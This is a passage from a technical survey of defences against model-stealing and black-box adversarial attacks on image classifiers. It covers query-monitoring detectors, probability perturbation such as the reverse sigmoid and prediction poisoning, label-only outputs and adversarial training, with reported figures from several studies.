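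The drop to 0% was unavoidable, because 200 queries split among 100 clients is only two each. A real attack would be much larger. If 100 accounts shared GSBA's million training queries, each would send 10,000, far more than PRADA or HODA needs. Keeping every account below 100 queries would take more than 10,000 accounts, so the value of a per-client detector depends on how hard it is to open an account. The total price of the queries is another obstacle, and splitting them among more accounts doesn't reduce it. *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (Lee, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) gives a price of $1–$10 per 1,000 queries for commercial image classifiers, so a million would cost $1,000 to $10,000.

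FlowGuard's false alarms are a serious drawback. Suppose 1% of 10,000 queries come from a MAZE attack. The detector would block about 97 of those 100 queries, but also 1,683 of the 9,900 legitimate ones, so about one blocked query in 18 would be malicious. A lower threshold could remove nearly all the false alarms in the DisGUIDE test, where the scores of legitimate and attack queries hardly overlapped. In the MAZE test, it would also let more attack queries through. Schwarzer and colleagues ran each test once, on one dataset, and did not test an attacker who knew about the detector.

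GSBA would probably be harder for FlowGuard to block than MAZE or DisGUIDE. Those two attacks train their generators without real images, and the results are improbable as photographs. GSBA trains its generator against a discriminator trained on real photographs, so its images should score higher. FlowGuard might still block many queries early in training, before the generator produces realistic images.

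Once training is over, these detectors have no more queries to analyse. *PRADA* suggests similar monitoring for per-image query attacks, which send the target thousands of slightly different versions of one image. A defence that looks for such near-duplicates cannot detect GSBA or PGD on a discriminative surrogate, because the target receives only the finished adversarial image.

### Altered probabilities

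Instead of blocking a query, the defender can return misleading probabilities. Lee and colleagues proposed the reverse sigmoid, which replaces each probability yⱼ with

ŷⱼ = α·[yⱼ − β·(s(γ·s⁻¹(yⱼ)) − ½)],

where s is the sigmoid function, s(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), β and γ control the size and shape of the change, and α makes the results add up to 1. The formula lowers high probabilities and raises low ones. With β = 0.6 and γ = 0.5, for example, probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 become 0.606, 0.197 and 0.198. The label stays the same, but the second and third classes are now almost indistinguishable. Because different inputs to the formula can give the same output, an attacker who knows it cannot simply reverse it.

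On CIFAR-10, with 19,200 queries, the defence lowered the surrogate's agreement with the target from 82% to 40%. It reduced the target's accuracy only from 75% to 73%, but changed its label on 15% of images. An attacker who trained only on labels still reached 78% agreement, but needed four times as many queries as an attacker using the undefended target's probabilities.

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, choose the false probabilities to interfere with the surrogate's training. When an attacker trains on a probability vector y with cross-entropy, the update to the surrogate's weights follows

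Σₖ yₖ ∇ log qₖ(x),

where q is the surrogate's output. The defender looks for a vector ỹ that turns this update as far as possible from its original direction, while the sum of the absolute changes to the probabilities stays within a limit ε. To do this, the defender tries giving each class in turn a probability of 1, picks the class that turns the update most, and mixes it with the true answer. The defender cannot see the attacker's surrogate, so a randomly initialised network takes its place in the calculation.

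The original cat photograph from the first section has probabilities of 0.60 for cat, 0.30 for dog and 0.10 for fox. If fox changes the direction of the update most and ε is 0.5, the defender returns 0.43, 0.22 and 0.35. The label is still cat, but it changes to fox once ε exceeds 0.6.

This defence can greatly reduce the surrogate's accuracy. Against Knockoff Nets with 50,000 queries, it reduced the surrogate's accuracy on MNIST from 99.1% to 69.8%, while the target lost less than one point. For a classifier of bird species, the surrogate's accuracy dropped from 65.1% to 41.9%, and the target lost two points. The defence treats each answer separately, so spreading queries across several accounts doesn't help the attacker. However, it harms clients who need reliable probabilities, even when the labels stay correct.

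A version that never changes the label failed against an attacker who used only labels, for the same reason as the reverse sigmoid. The version that may change labels lowered the accuracy of such an attacker's surrogate by 9 points on CIFAR-10. However, Orekondy and colleagues did not measure how well adversarial examples transferred, and an inaccurate surrogate can still be useful for an attack.

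In GSBA, altered probabilities would distort the auxiliary classifier, and the generator would then learn from it. The poisoning method assumes cross-entropy, but GSBA uses squared distance when it has probabilities, so poisoning could have a smaller or larger effect on GSBA than in these tests. A change that preserves every label leaves the decision boundary unchanged, however, so the attacker can still locate it from labels.

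### Label-only answers

The simplest change to the classifier's answers is to return only labels, without probabilities. This protects little against GSBA if its reported results hold, because its success rate with labels was at most 3.4 points lower than with probabilities for untargeted attacks, and at most 8.1 points lower for targeted ones.

Withholding probabilities reduced transfer more in earlier tests. *PRADA* trained surrogates on 50 real MNIST images per class, with no synthetic queries. Untargeted adversarial examples transferred to the target 65% of the time when it returned probabilities and 48% when it returned only labels, though probabilities raised test agreement by no more than 3 points. The difference from GSBA may come from the number of queries, since *PRADA* used 500 and GSBA used a million. An attacker with a large query budget can compensate for less informative answers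 by collecting more of them, so withholding probabilities is more useful when combined with a strict query limit.

*PRADA* also suggests returning the second or third most probable class to a client after an alarm. These false labels would distort the boundary learned by both a discriminative surrogate and GSBA's auxiliary classifier. A false alarm would be a serious problem, because a legitimate client would then receive wrong answers.

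### Adversarial training

Defences at the first two stages try to stop the attacker from learning where the decision boundary is. Adversarial training moves the boundary away from natural images, which makes knowing its position less useful. If the boundary is farther from an image than the perturbation budget allows, neither PGD on a surrogate nor a search of a generator can succeed.

Even within the budget, a more distant boundary requires a better surrogate. In the linear toy model with an l2 step of 1.74, doubling the distance to the boundary from 0.5 to 1.0 raises the number of labels needed from about 430 to about 2,400.

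The best evidence comes from transfer attacks on ImageNet classifiers. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran 13 black-box attacks with an l-infinity budget of 4/255. LGV, a strong transfer attack that uses many slight variants of the surrogate, succeeded on 87.39% of images against a standard target and 2.17% against an adversarially trained target from 2020. Defences that did well against white-box attacks also did well against black-box ones, but the newest defences added little further protection.

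Adversarially trained surrogates do better against such targets, raising success by an average of 6.49 percentage points in tests by Djilani and colleagues. For BASES, which combines several surrogates and adjusts their weights using the target's outputs, success against the most robust targets rose from 1.26% to 12.55%.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern with the same budget. Hardly any attacks transferred from a standard ResNet-50 to an adversarially trained one, but between adversarially trained networks with different architectures, PGD attacks succeeded 5.8% of the time on average. The highest rate, from a Swin-B to another transformer, ViT-B, was 13.6%, about a third of the 42.0% that white-box PGD reached on the ViT-B.

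None of these surrogates was trained on the target's outputs. A copy of a robust target might inherit some of its robustness and transfer better than a standard network, or it might learn the same labels from more fragile features. Either outcome would cause difficulties for GSBA. If the auxiliary classifier reproduces the target's boundary accurately, the generated images will lie further from photographs, and more searches will end outside the budget. If it puts the boundary too close to natural images, the search may find an image within the budget that the target still labels correctly.

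Adversarial training does not remove the threat completely. The per-image attack NATTACK still fooled an adversarially trained network on almost half of the images. Adversarial training also often lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

Purification, which tries to remove adversarial changes before classification, looks less dependable. Wang, Zheng and colleagues made adversarial examples using one diffusion-based purifier and tested them against eight others, including simple filters and JPEG compression. The attack success rate ranged from 58.0% to 96.2% with a perturbation limit of 4/255. Every purifier fed the same classifier, and the attacker had full access to it, so an attacker who had to train a surrogate would probably do worse.

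Testing GSBA on an adversarially trained target would help show how much its success depends on standard training. The test would have to include checking the target's label, because many generated images could meet the distance limit without changing that label.
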